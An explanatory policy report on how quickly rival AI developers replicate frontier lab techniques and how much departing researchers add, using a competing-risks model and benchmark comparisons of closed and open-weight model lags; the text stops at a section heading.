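# Independent Replication of Frontier AI Techniques and How Much Departing Researchers Add to the Leak

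## The claim and the terms it uses

A handful of companies, called frontier labs, train artificial intelligence models at or near the best capability of the day. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The labs keep many of their methods secret, but rivals often develop equivalents within months. Some people in the United States want the government to merge the labs into a single supervised project. If that happened, some researchers would probably leave for other employers or start their own companies. The question is whether their knowledge would speed up the people they went to work with, or whether those people would have learned it anyway.

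In this report, "forced consolidation" means a government compelling private frontier labs to combine into one supervised body. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) analyses a version in which the US government takes direct control of all work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in every cognitive area. One legal route might be the Defense Production Act, which lets the executive compel companies to accept defence contracts and lets it control how scarce materials and services reach the market. By monopolising the necessary computing power, the government could in effect ban frontier training elsewhere without owning any lab. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that the feasibility of this is contested, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. In *IV. The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness*, former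 OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted a smoother process in which the labs would merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks).

Leakage matters to advocates of a merger because many of them want one for the sake of secrecy. Aschenbrenner thinks that security alone is enough to make a government project necessary, and *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) contains the flat assertion that Chinese espionage has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab. A merger that drove researchers out, with the labs' methods in their heads, would undo some of the security its advocates hoped to gain. Opponents can count that as a cost. How large a cost depends on whether the methods would have spread regardless. (Plenty of people in the wider quarrel over nationalisation have other concerns. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize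 Them* (2026) starts from the labs' surrender to market incentives, and Adam Thierer, in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), objects to central control as such.)

### The argument in three steps

The case for thinking that departures would give away little goes roughly like this:

Step 1: Other developers match a frontier lab's new technique within months.

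Step 2: They can do so without hiring the people who developed it.

Step 3: Therefore researchers who leave a frontier lab speed up other developers by only a little.

In this argument, a technique is a method of building or training a model, not the trained model itself. Replication means that another developer reaches the same capability using the same or an equivalent technique.

The evidence for fast matching is fairly good. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from a research group that collects data on AI progress, gives the standard example of several labs following OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, within months. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced models that anyone can download only several months behind the best proprietary ones, though that gap is in general capability and isn't direct evidence about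 any one technique.

Even if developers do match each other's techniques quickly, the conclusion could still be false, because it compares two situations. In one, researchers leave and take their knowledge to other developers. In the other, the same developers work through the same months and nobody with inside knowledge joins them. Only one of these happens. Suppose a company matches a rival's technique six months after the rival announces it. Without its new hires, the company might have needed the same six months, in which case they added nothing, or it might have needed ten, in which case they saved it four months, and the observed lag would be six months in both cases.

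Researchers already move between labs all the time. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes frontier AI as closer to "a single, tightly connected ecosystem" than a set of isolated rivals, with companies hiring from the same small pool of people. The short replication lags on record occurred under these conditions, so they may be short partly because staff move. If so, they are not evidence that staff movement is unimportant.

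The opposite mistake, which is just as easy to make, is to think that finding an ex-employee on the team that replicated a technique refutes the claim. Suppose a former employee explains a technique to a new employer in March, and the original lab publishes a paper about it in April. The technique did arrive through the hire, but the hire saved a month at most.

The claim therefore depends almost entirely on whether followers could have replicated the techniques without the departing researchers, which nobody can observe directly. How much delay counts as "a little" is also disputable. Four months is short compared with the life of a patent, but Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of months could decide a military conflict.

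### What goes into a model

The systems discussed here are mostly large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT. These models are neural networks, which are made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The strengths of the connections are called weights, and a model has billions of them. Training adjusts the weights until the model does well at its task. Anyone who then has the file of weights and enough suitable chips can run the model. Compute means computational resources, which include the chips, the software and infrastructure around them, and sometimes the number of calculations they perform.

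Training has two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from enormous amounts of it. This produces a base model, which can continue a passage but makes a poor assistant. Post-training turns it into the assistant people talk to. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) explains one common stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers adjust the language model to produce answers that a separate reward model scores highly. In a newer method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model tries a problem many times and a program, rather than a reward model, checks whether each answer is correct. This works for problems such as arithmetic and coding. Developers use it to build reasoning models, which write out a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer.

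According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use, while earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more data. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) offers GPT-5 as the clearest case, because OpenAI used less compute to pretrain it than to pretrain its predecessor, GPT-4.5, and got a better model through post-training. This shift matters for departures because a company can buy scale, but a post-training technique is at least partly know-how that researchers can take with them when they leave. They would still need funding to make much use of it, since the *International AI Safety Report* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

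Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it and modify it. Users can reach a closed model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude, only through a service that its owner controls. A company that releases a model's weights may still not disclose the data and training runs that produced it, so releasing the weights does not always reveal the technique.

### Six routes

Knowledge of a technique can reach another developer by any of six routes.

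- Publication. In 2017 Google researchers described the transformer, a neural network design, in a paper that anyone could read. Most leading models now use it.
- Inference from the announcement or product. A small academic team came fairly close to AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, and did so from a broad outline of the design.
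- Distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this with its Claude models. (Strictly, as Epoch AI points out, the word means training on the "teacher" model's full probabilities over possible outputs. Most people now use it loosely, for training on the finished text.)
- Independent discovery. Two labs read the same paper about rewarding a model for correct answers, and each decides to try the method on a much larger model, with no contact between them.
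- Staff movement. A researcher leaves OpenAI for Mistral AI, a French developer, and remembers what worked.
- Theft. An intruder, or an employee working for someone else, copies the training code from a lab's servers.

Real cases combine these ways of acquiring a technique. In a single quarter, a team might read a paper, study a rival's product, train on some of that product's outputs and hire one of the rival's engineers. Afterwards, the team's members might not know which of these mattered most.

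Epoch AI counts gossip as a way that techniques spread. Gossip does carry inside knowledge, but the people who talk keep their jobs, and it would go on at some level even if no one resigned. It therefore belongs with publication and the other background routes when measuring what departures add. A departure adds only what those routes would not have delivered, or would have delivered later.

### From knowing it can be done to doing it

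"Learning a technique" can mean several things, and different routes supply different ones. If a lab announces a model that solves competition mathematics by reasoning at length, rivals learn from the announcement alone that this is possible. Competitors who had been unsure whether the approach would work then put a lot of effort into it. Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect, after the running record that other athletes soon broke once one man had shown it could be done.

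Knowing the idea, by contrast, might mean knowing that the lab used reinforcement learning with a program checking the answers. Somebody could tell another person that in one sentence.

Making the idea work takes longer. Researchers have to work out which problems the model should practise on, how hard those problems should be, what to do when the model gets wrong answers past the checking program, and why a training run that worked on a hundred chips fails on ten thousand. People who have done this know a good deal that they never wrote down, and some of it they could not write down if they tried. Know-how that people pick up by doing the work is usually called tacit knowledge.

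Epoch AI has some evidence that working out a technique takes a lot of compute even for companies well placed to copy it. MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers, still use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs, and Epoch AI concludes that borrowed knowledge has not let them skip the experiments. This evidence is only suggestive, because companies also run experiments on their own ideas. Epoch AI also points out that even a company that understood a rival's technique on the day of its release would have to launch a new training run, which might take three months.

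The claim about departures is therefore more plausible for some kinds of knowledge than for others. Once a lab has announced a result, everyone knows it is possible, and the idea behind it often gets out soon afterwards. A researcher who leaves at that point can add little about whether the method works or the idea behind it, but may still have a lot to add about how to make it work. When someone leaves before the announcement, even the fact that the method works may still be secret. A merger would happen while the labs still had unfinished, unannounced projects, so at least some of the people who left because of it would know about results that no outsider had heard of.

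### Departures and stolen files

In this report, a departure means a researcher leaving a lab for another employer or a new company, taking what they know but not necessarily any files. File theft is a separate matter, even when a departing researcher commits it.

The difference between theft and a researcher's departure is largest for weights. A thief can copy a trained model's weights, but a researcher who leaves without any files cannot hand over the model, because nobody can memorise billions of numbers. Whoever receives stolen weights can run the model as soon as they have the chips, even if they don't understand how the lab trained it. A departed researcher's new employer gets help with a technique but still has to find the data, compute and time to use it. A thief may also take training code or internal documents, which is why theft is listed among the routes by which techniques spread.

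Much of the writing about mergers and security is about model weights. Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) tentatively opposes centralisation because it would concentrate power. It also considers whether a single project would be safer from spies. Such a project would have fewer security systems to defend and more money to defend them, but it would be a more tempting target, and Forethought could not tell which effect would be larger. This reasoning is about stealing models and does not carry over to people who resign.

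The defences differ too, because better server security doesn't protect what a person remembers. Aschenbrenner's proposed project would restrict the researchers themselves, with extreme vetting, constant monitoring, work inside secure government facilities and "reduced freedom to leave". China has already tried a little of this, temporarily barring the founders of Manus, an AI company with Chinese origins, from leaving the country while it made Meta give up its purchase of the company. Hindustan Times' *China's AI entrepreneurs are trying to leave the country* reports that Chinese founders have kept moving to Singapore since then, but more discreetly.

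## A way to calculate what departures add

The baseline lag is the time a follower would take to match a technique if nobody with inside knowledge joined it. Marginal leakage is the baseline lag minus the lag when departures occur.

The model below is an illustration made for this report, not a published method. It can be worked by hand, and it is useful mainly for showing which quantities the answer depends on.

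### The waiting time

A follower's lag is its waiting time plus its build time. The waiting time lasts until the follower learns the key idea, by whichever route comes first. The build time is how long it then needs to make the idea work.

Suppose that each route works at a constant rate, meaning that the chance of the idea arriving next week is the same however many weeks have already gone by. A route that takes three months on average has a rate of 1/3 per month. Let b be the combined rate of every route except departures, and d the rate of departures. When several such routes operate side by side, their rates add up, so the average wait is 1/b without departures and 1/(b + d) with them. The time saved is

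1/b − 1/(b + d) = d / (b(b + d))

If the other routes take three months on average and departures alone would take six, then b is 1/3 per month and d is 1/6 per month. Together they make 1/2, so the average wait falls from three months to two. Departures come first d/(b + d) of the time, which here is one time in three. When a departure comes first, it saves the follower another three months of waiting on average, so the average saving over all cases is one third of three months, or one month.

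The rate d is much lower than a lab's staff turnover, because it counts only people who know the technique and join a particular follower. If one person who knows the technique leaves the lab each month, and one in six of these people joins that follower, then d is 1/6 per month.

The next table keeps departures at six months and varies the other routes.

| Average wait, other routes only | Average wait with departures | Time saved | How often a departure comes first |
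|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.9 months | 0.1 months | 14% |
| 3 months | 2 months | 1 month | 33% |
| 6 months | 3 months | 3 months | 50% |
| 18 months | 4.5 months | 13.5 months | 75% |

The same departures are worth about four days in the top row and more than a year in the bottom one. Most of the disagreement about departures is therefore really a disagreement about b, that is, about how quickly techniques spread when nobody moves. (A closed, merged project would change b as well as d.)

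Real rates aren't constant. If a lab published everything exactly three months after finishing it, a follower would never wait longer than that. With departures at the same rate as before, the average wait would be about 2.4 months and the saving about 0.6 months. The average saving of one month in the example therefore depends partly on the chance that the other routes are very slow.

### Newcomers and the build time

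The formula covers only the wait. If a lab has already published its idea, the wait is zero with or without departures, so the formula gives zero for what a researcher hired from that lab adds. But someone who has made the method work before may shorten the build from, say, four months to three, and the month saved also counts as marginal leakage.

Economists have some evidence that new hires help companies use ideas that are already public. In *Recruiting for Ideas*, Singh and Agrawal (2010) measured how much more often companies cited an inventor's earlier patents after hiring the inventor, and compared that change with the change for similar patents. They needed the comparison because companies tend to recruit from fields they already work in and would have cited some of those patents anyway. Use of the recruit's earlier inventions rose by about 202% on average. Anyone could have read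 the patents before the hire, so most of this increase probably didn't come from learning secrets. Singh and Agrawal also estimate that almost half of the increase came from recruits continuing to use their own ideas. Because the study measures citations, it can't show how much sooner anything got built.

For language models, Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Rethink Priorities, 2022) gives some rough estimates in months. It examines how models similar to OpenAI's GPT-3 spread. OpenAI had published GPT-3's hyperparameters, the settings developers choose before training starts. Cottier thinks this saved EleutherAI, an independent research collective, about a month on its own model, with a 90% confidence interval of zero to three months. A departing researcher could remember settings like these. He also estimates that the lack of ready-made training code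 delayed EleutherAI by two months and Meta by only two weeks, probably because Meta had more resources and talent. If a newcomer's know-how works similarly, it saves a small follower more time than a large one.

Money can replace some of this experience. Cottier estimated that a developer with about $2 million to spend on compute could have replicated GPT-3 only with the people and hardware of one of the top three to seven labs. With about $10 million, it could have afforded more failures, and about four people with two years' relevant experience between them would have been enough. The costs are out of date, but the trade-off probably still holds, so a newcomer who knows which experiments will fail probably helps most at a company that can't afford to run them.

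### Routes that depend on each other

Adding the rates together assumes that the routes are independent, so that when one would deliver an idea has nothing to do with when another would. They probably are not. Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) asked 650 managers in 130 lines of business how well various methods worked for learning about a competitor's innovation. The ratings for publications and technical meetings, conversations with the innovator's employees, and hiring those employees were strongly correlated. Industries in which companies learn a lot by hiring therefore tend to be ones in which they also learn a lot by talking and reading. The ratings are opinions about whole industries, so they are evidence against independence but don't show when any one idea arrived by each route.

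Dependence can make departures matter less than the formula implies. Suppose half of the departures that would bring the follower a technique happen on the day the lab publishes it, perhaps because researchers wait for their paper to come out before they resign. The average wait is still three months without departures and six months through departures alone. But only the other half of the departures, about one every twelve months, can deliver the idea early. The average wait with departures is then 2.4 months instead of 2, and the saving is 0.6 months instead of 1.

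It can also make them matter more, because companies have most reason to recruit people who know things they can't find out any other way. If companies recruit such people, departing researchers will tend to bring early the techniques that would have arrived late by the other routes, and the true saving will be larger than the formula gives. Both effects probably occur in AI, but nobody knows which is stronger.

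A departure can also speed up the other routes. Someone who leaves a secretive lab for a company that publishes its methods may publish the technique there, making it available to every other follower. By the definitions used here, that is part of what the departure added, though a count of who hired whom would miss it.

### Many techniques at once

A frontier model depends on many techniques, and a follower that has nine of the ten it needs may still be stuck. Suppose the follower searches for all ten at the same time, and each takes three months on average to arrive. The first arrives after 3/10 of a month on average. The next takes another 3/9 of a month, the one after that 3/8, and so on until the last, which takes another three months. The total is about 8.8 months, compared with an average of three for any single technique.

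Now suppose a newcomer brings five of the ten. The follower waits 3/5 of a month for the next one, then 3/4, and so on, and has the full set after about 6.9 months. The newcomer brought half the knowledge but saved only about 22% of the time, because the follower skipped the early part of the collection, which is the quickest.

A newcomer who brings one of ten missing techniques saves a company 0.3 months, and one who brings the last missing technique saves it three months. Ten people who each know a different one of these techniques therefore save a company the full 8.8 months if they all join it, but only about nine days per company if they join ten different ones.

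The techniques also won't be equally secret. Suppose nine of them take one month each on average and the tenth takes twelve. Collecting the set takes about 12.4 months. A departing researcher who brings the nine easy ones reduces this to 12 months, while one who brings only the hard one reduces it to about 2.8. The effect of a departure therefore depends more on whether the researcher knows the technique that would have arrived last than on how many techniques they know.

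A follower may wait longest for something other than knowledge, such as chips. If its chips won't be ready until month fifteen, a newcomer who completes the set of techniques in month three instead of month twelve may save the follower nothing, or may spare it only the experiments it would have run badly in the meantime.

### What outsiders can observe

Outsiders can see when a lab announces a capability and when a follower releases something comparable, which gives an observed lag. They can also see when papers appear and, often, when researchers change employers. They usually can't see when the lab first had the technique, which may be long before the announcement, or when the follower learned the idea, so they can't separate the waiting time from the build time.

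Research on older industries measured these two parts separately. Mansfield, an economist, studied the waiting time. He gathered data from 100 American firms in the 1980s and found that the details of a new product or process generally reached rivals within about a year. Levin and colleagues studied how long it took to duplicate an innovation. For a major new process that the innovator hadn't patented, it typically took one to three years in 84 of 129 lines of business. Both figures come from industries where companies could hire each other's staff, so neither is a baseline for how quickly techniques spread without departures.

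Evidence from other industries doesn't settle the relative size of d either. The managers rated hiring at about 4 on a seven-point scale, close to publications and below a company's own research. The average rating was 5.1 in 43 lines of business, where hiring was the best way to learn about a new process, but 2.4 in another 19, and we can only guess which group AI resembles.

Even with perfect records of when many techniques reached a follower and by which route, an analyst would have to assume that the routes are independent. On that assumption, if the average wait was two months and departures came first one time in three, the analyst could calculate that b = 1/3 and d = 1/6. But when a new hire delivers an idea first, nobody finds out when it would have arrived by another route. Statisticians call this the problem of competing risks. It first came up with causes of death, because when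 someone dies of one disease, nobody finds out when another would have killed them. Rodríguez (2001) explains in *Competing Risks* that analysts can estimate the effect of removing one cause only by assuming that the causes are independent, and that the data cannot test that assumption.

Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, proved that for any recorded pattern of first arrivals, some set of independent causes would produce exactly the same pattern. A model with independent routes can therefore fit the records perfectly even when the real routes are not independent.

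His own example shows how far off an estimate that assumes independence can be. It has two causes of death, related so that when one would strike late, the other tends to strike early. Let the first cause stand for all the other routes, the second for departures, and his units of age for months. The example then matches a situation in which companies recruit for what they can't read about. In the version where the two causes are more strongly related, the other routes alone would take ten months on average, and with departures the wait is about 1.8 months, so the true saving is 8.2 months (these figures are calculated from his formulas). An analyst who had perfect records but assumed independence would calculate that the other routes alone take only about 3.1 months, and would put the saving at 1.4 months.

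*The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) sets out conditions under which additional explanatory variables can separate the causes. In the version Rodríguez describes, the variable must affect one cause and none of the others. A change in the law on non-compete agreements might qualify if it altered how often researchers moved without affecting the other causes. As Rodríguez points out, nobody can test the assumption that the other causes are unaffected, either.

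The phrase "without departures" also needs a definition. Prentice, Kalbfleisch and Peterson argue that the question of what would happen if a cause were removed is not well posed until someone specifies how it is removed. A government could stop departures by forbidding researchers to resign, which might also make them afraid to talk to friends at other companies. A lab could stop them by paying more, and its researchers would go on talking. Followers could also spend the salaries on experiments instead of hiring those researchers. Each of these gives a different baseline lag.

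In practice someone has to guess the baseline. Cottier guessed that if the papers on GPT-3 and the scaling research behind it had not been published, it would have taken six months for another developer to discover either. His 90% confidence interval ran from one month to eighteen. He left staff leaks and espionage out of his study, so his figure can serve as a rough estimate of 1/b for an idea that a lab keeps to itself. The first column of the table above includes one, six and eighteen months, and the time that departures save in the table ranges from four days to thirteen and a half months. Cottier knew the field well and had interviewed or emailed about thirty experts, so a casual guess seems unlikely to be more precise.

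### Common errors

Treating a short lag as proof that departures add little, the mistake described earlier, can lead to a large underestimate of their effect. In the table, a follower that would take six months through other routes alone takes three when departures also occur, and one that would take eighteen months takes four and a half. Both look like fast followers from outside, only six weeks apart, but departures saved the first three months and the second more than a year.

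Another mistake is to count only the techniques that somebody has matched. If followers take twelve months on average to match a technique, at a constant rate, then one year after the release of a hundred techniques they will have matched about 63, with an average lag of five months. An observer who averages only those lags will conclude that followers are more than twice as fast as they are. If the rate really is constant, the observer can correct this by adding up the months that all hundred techniques have gone unmatched and dividing by 63, which gives twelve again. This requires a list of unmatched techniques, however, and labs don't announce everything they have. Even for GPT-3, Rethink Priorities knew of two explicit attempts at replication, of which one took two years and the other had not succeeded, so an average of the successful attempts would leave out the second.

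People also credit staff with gains that came from compute. Meta replicated GPT-3 with a core team of 11, compared with OpenAI's 25, and Cottier estimates that the final training run cost Meta $1.7 million and OpenAI $12 million. The lower cost may be due partly to hardware rather than know-how, because Meta trained on a newer chip that could be up to six times as efficient. Cottier judges that access to compute was the main obstacle to building such models, with expertise second. A start-up founded by people from a frontier lab often raises a lot of money because of who they are, and spends much of it on chips. If it then catches up quickly, its founders' knowledge may have saved it months, or it may have been able to afford more experiments than its rivals.

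## Measuring how far followers trail

Most estimates of an observed lag come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks used to score models, such as science problems or bugs in real software. If a leading model and a follower's model both have scores on the same benchmark, anyone can compare those scores and the models' release dates to work out how far apart they were.

### Starting and stopping the clock

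The basic method is to pick a benchmark score and measure the time from when a leading model first reaches it to when a follower's model does. OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1, on 12 September 2024, and it set new highs on several benchmarks. DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, on 20 January 2025, and it reached several of the same scores. The lag on those scores was 130 days, or 4.3 months.

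An analyst who wants to know whether lags are growing has to decide whether to record the 4.3 months under September 2024 or January 2025. Under September 2024, it is the time followers took to reach what was then the best level. Under January 2025, it is the age of the level that the best open-weight model had just reached. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous newsletter writer scaling01 (2026) calls the first the forward-looking gap and the second the backward-looking gap.

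Published figures for the current lag are nearly always backward-looking, measuring how long ago the leaders reached the level followers have now. How long followers will take to match this year's best models isn't known yet, because they haven't matched many of those models' scores. Averaging only the matched scores would make the lag look too short, because it leaves out the gaps that are still growing. Counting only the techniques that somebody has matched creates the same bias.

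A government thinking about a merger would want the forward-looking figure, since it concerns what the labs have now. It can differ greatly from the backward-looking one. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, scaling01 estimated that the model was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind the American frontier, looking backward. Using trend lines to look forward, the same writer projected that Chinese developers would take about 11 months to match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had launched in April. This forecast holds only if Chinese developers keep improving at the rate of their past models.

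### One score from many benchmarks

A single benchmark stops being useful once the leading models get nearly everything right, so analysts who want a long record combine many. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, does this with item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. The method estimates how hard each benchmark is and how sharply scores on it rise with ability, then gives each model the ability score that best predicts its results. The models don't all have to be tested on the same benchmarks.

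In October 2025 Epoch AI used the index to compare the best open-weight model with the best model of any kind at each level of ability since January 2023. The open-weight models were 3.5 months behind on average, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The gap varied widely. DeepSeek-V2 caught up with GPT-4 after about 14 months, but Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model for several weeks in the summer of 2024, until OpenAI released o1-mini.

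Epoch AI repeated the exercise in May 2026 and calculated the lag differently. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, its researchers took the best open-weight model available and looked for the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. They counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of many re-estimates of the index, each made from resampled benchmark scores. This rule is generous to followers, and when they instead required the open-weight model's main estimate to be strictly higher, the average lag rose to six months.

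The choice of rule therefore made more difference than the passage of time. The rise from three months to four is well inside the October confidence interval, so it is weak evidence that open-weight developers were falling further behind.

Leading labs' best scores rise in jumps, so even a single follower's lag can have two reasonable values. In the May data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, has an index score of 151.6. That lies between GPT-5, released in August 2025 with a score of 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released that November with a score of 153.5. The lag is 8.4 months counting from GPT-5 and 5.0 months counting from Gemini 3 Pro. scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth line through each side's best scores and measure the distance between the lines, which avoids the choice but can hide a sudden change in the trend.

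The choice of index can matter even more. On the index from Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, scaling01 found Kimi K3 only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the Epoch index. The Epoch figure relies on scaling01's own preliminary calculation of K3's score. K3 is good at short coding problems and at agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with software tools, and these together make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index.

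### Public and private tests

Developers can see the questions in a public benchmark. The answers may get into their training data by accident, or a team may tune its model to raise the score without making it much better at anything else. A private benchmark is harder to prepare for because the evaluator keeps the tasks secret.

An informal 2026 tally used 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private, to make about 110 measurements of lag like the one between o1-preview and R1. Open-weight models trailed by four to six months on the public benchmarks and by eight to ten on the private ones. On both sets the lag was smallest around January 2025, when R1 came out, and has grown since. The data are patchy. Developers reported many of the older scores themselves, and some of the private benchmarks are not completely private. OpenAI had access to some of the FrontierMath problems, for example,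 which could have raised a closed model's score and made the lag look longer. Hosting can create a similar bias, because evaluators who want to keep their questions secret often run open-weight models through outside companies, and a badly configured server can lower a model's score.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, avoided the hosting problem by running DeepSeek V4 Pro on chips it rented itself. CAISI (2026) evaluated the model in April 2026 and checked its set-up by reproducing one of DeepSeek's published scores. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was about level with models released two months earlier. On a set of benchmarks CAISI had committed to in advance, it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old.

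| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions, public) | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school competition maths, public) | 97 | 92 | 100 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles, public) | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, semi-private) | 46 | 63 | 79 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language, private) | 44 | 60 | 78 |

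Part of the gap between public and private results is probably a gap between easy benchmarks and hard ones. V4 Pro matches or beats Opus 4.6 on the first two benchmarks and is 16 or 17 points behind it on the last two, which looks like a sign of training to the test. But every model scores 90% or above on the first two, so even models that differed a lot would score about the same on them. V4 Pro also does badly on the hacking puzzles, even though they are public.

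CAISI also used item response theory to combine its results, giving equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Each 400-point increase on its scale multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

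Two months later another Chinese developer, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), did better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged this open-weight model, released on 16 June, to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier. GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench, against 61% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 80% for Mythos Preview, although Z.ai had claimed that the model's coding ability lay between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 did 5–10% worse on mathematics without Z.ai's special prompt.

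### Lags in hacking skills

Governments have put particular effort into measuring the lag in cybersecurity, because that is how long defenders have to prepare before anyone can download the same abilities. The UK's AI Security Institute compared models in July 2026, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months.

The lower figure comes from 70 narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty, each testing one skill, such as finding a flaw in a website. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro was about five months behind.

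The higher figure comes from simulated networks in which a model must carry out a whole attack by itself. One has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and wasn't among the best at hacking even when it was new. AISI considers this weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has few networks, and because a model that stalls halfway may lack either hacking skill or the ability to stick to a long plan. AISI also made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance, and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly.

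Two other groups got similar results by different methods. Lyptus Research measured the longest hacking tasks a model can complete, based on how long a human expert would need for them. Using 291 tasks, it found open-weight models about 5.7 months behind, The Decoder reports. CAISI's assessment found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on cybersecurity, which implies a lag of a little over four months.

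All of these comparisons may be out of date, since closed models improved unusually quickly in the spring of 2026. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a separate index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend. AISI warned that its figures don't predict whether open-weight models will match that jump. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its research, gives the newest figure, a lag of six to seven months in October 2026 for GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model on the cybersecurity index. That is a little longer than AISI's lower figure. The list also shows that open-weight models were about seven months behind in September on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, even though the top score had risen from 28% to 80% in ten months.

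### Whether the lag is shrinking

Analysts disagree about the trend. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) at SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries, argue that open-weight developers are catching up twice as fast in each era as in the one before. They think no single set of benchmarks can cover the whole history, because developers exhaust each benchmark and move on. They therefore divided the history into three eras and chose different benchmarks for each. Within each era, they scaled the scores on each benchmark so that the best result was 100, then averaged each model's scaled scores. They ran most of the tests themselves, using the software and hardware that were in use when each open-weight model came out.

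The reasoning era began with o1-preview. Cloutier and colleagues found that R1 started 12.1 points behind it, and the gap closed only when DeepSeek released an improved R1 in May 2025, 8.5 months after o1-preview. The agentic era began in late 2025. Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months, which agrees with CAISI's comparison of GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.2.

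The lag did fall on these benchmarks, from 8.5 months to between 4.8 and six, but it fell by less than half, and the comparison uses very few model pairs. The start of an era is also a matter of opinion. Cloutier and colleagues start the agentic era with Opus 4.5 because AI experts mostly regard it as the first reliable agent, although GPT-5.2 scored higher on their benchmarks.

Other evidence is mixed. AISI measured a lag of six to ten months in hacking skills for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so its figure of four to seven months means the followers have narrowed the gap. In the tally of 17 benchmarks, the lag has grown since R1. These results don't necessarily contradict each other. The tally starts in January 2025, when R1 had just closed several gaps at once, so almost any later period would look worse by comparison. Cloutier and colleagues instead measure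 how long it took to match the model that opened each era, so a short-lived near-tie like R1's doesn't count as catching up.

### How far the closed labs trail each other

The leading closed labs are much closer to each other than open-weight developers are to them. The next table shows how many days OpenAI, Google and Anthropic took to match or beat a rival's score, based on the scores and release dates in Epoch AI's May 2026 data.

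| Score to match | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5: 150.0, 7 August 2025 | – | 103 | 182 |
| Gemini 3 Pro: 153.5, 18 November 2025 | 23 | – | 79 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex: 155.9, 5 February 2026 | – | 14 | 70 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro: 157.7, 5 March 2026 | – | more than 84 | 96 |

The 96 days in the last row uses the index score of 160 that scaling01 gives for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June. The median of the seven finished gaps is 79 days. The longest gap is as long as it is largely because of the rule for ties. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 came out 109 days after GPT-5 and scored 149.9, a tenth of a point too low to count here, although the uncertainty on both scores is several points.

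In the same data, the top score passed from OpenAI to Google in November 2025, back to OpenAI in December, to Google again in February and to OpenAI in March. The scores are too uncertain for any one of these changes to mean much, but together they suggest that OpenAI and Google were roughly level.

Some of the lag between such labs is the time until the follower's next release. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that OpenAI and Anthropic between them released a model every 51 days on average in the agentic era, compared with every 120 days in the reasoning era and every 213 before that. If each lab released a model about every hundred days, at staggered times, and always matched the other with its next one, the average lag would be about fifty days, even with both labs learning every technique on the same day.

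American labs hire from the same small pool and trail each other by two or three months, while the best open-weight developers, now mostly in China, trail by four to eight months. Staff movement may explain some of the difference, but the closed labs also have more chips and money, and they release models more often. Nobody has separated these causes, so we can't use the difference in lags to estimate how much departures contribute.

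### Why these are not lags in techniques

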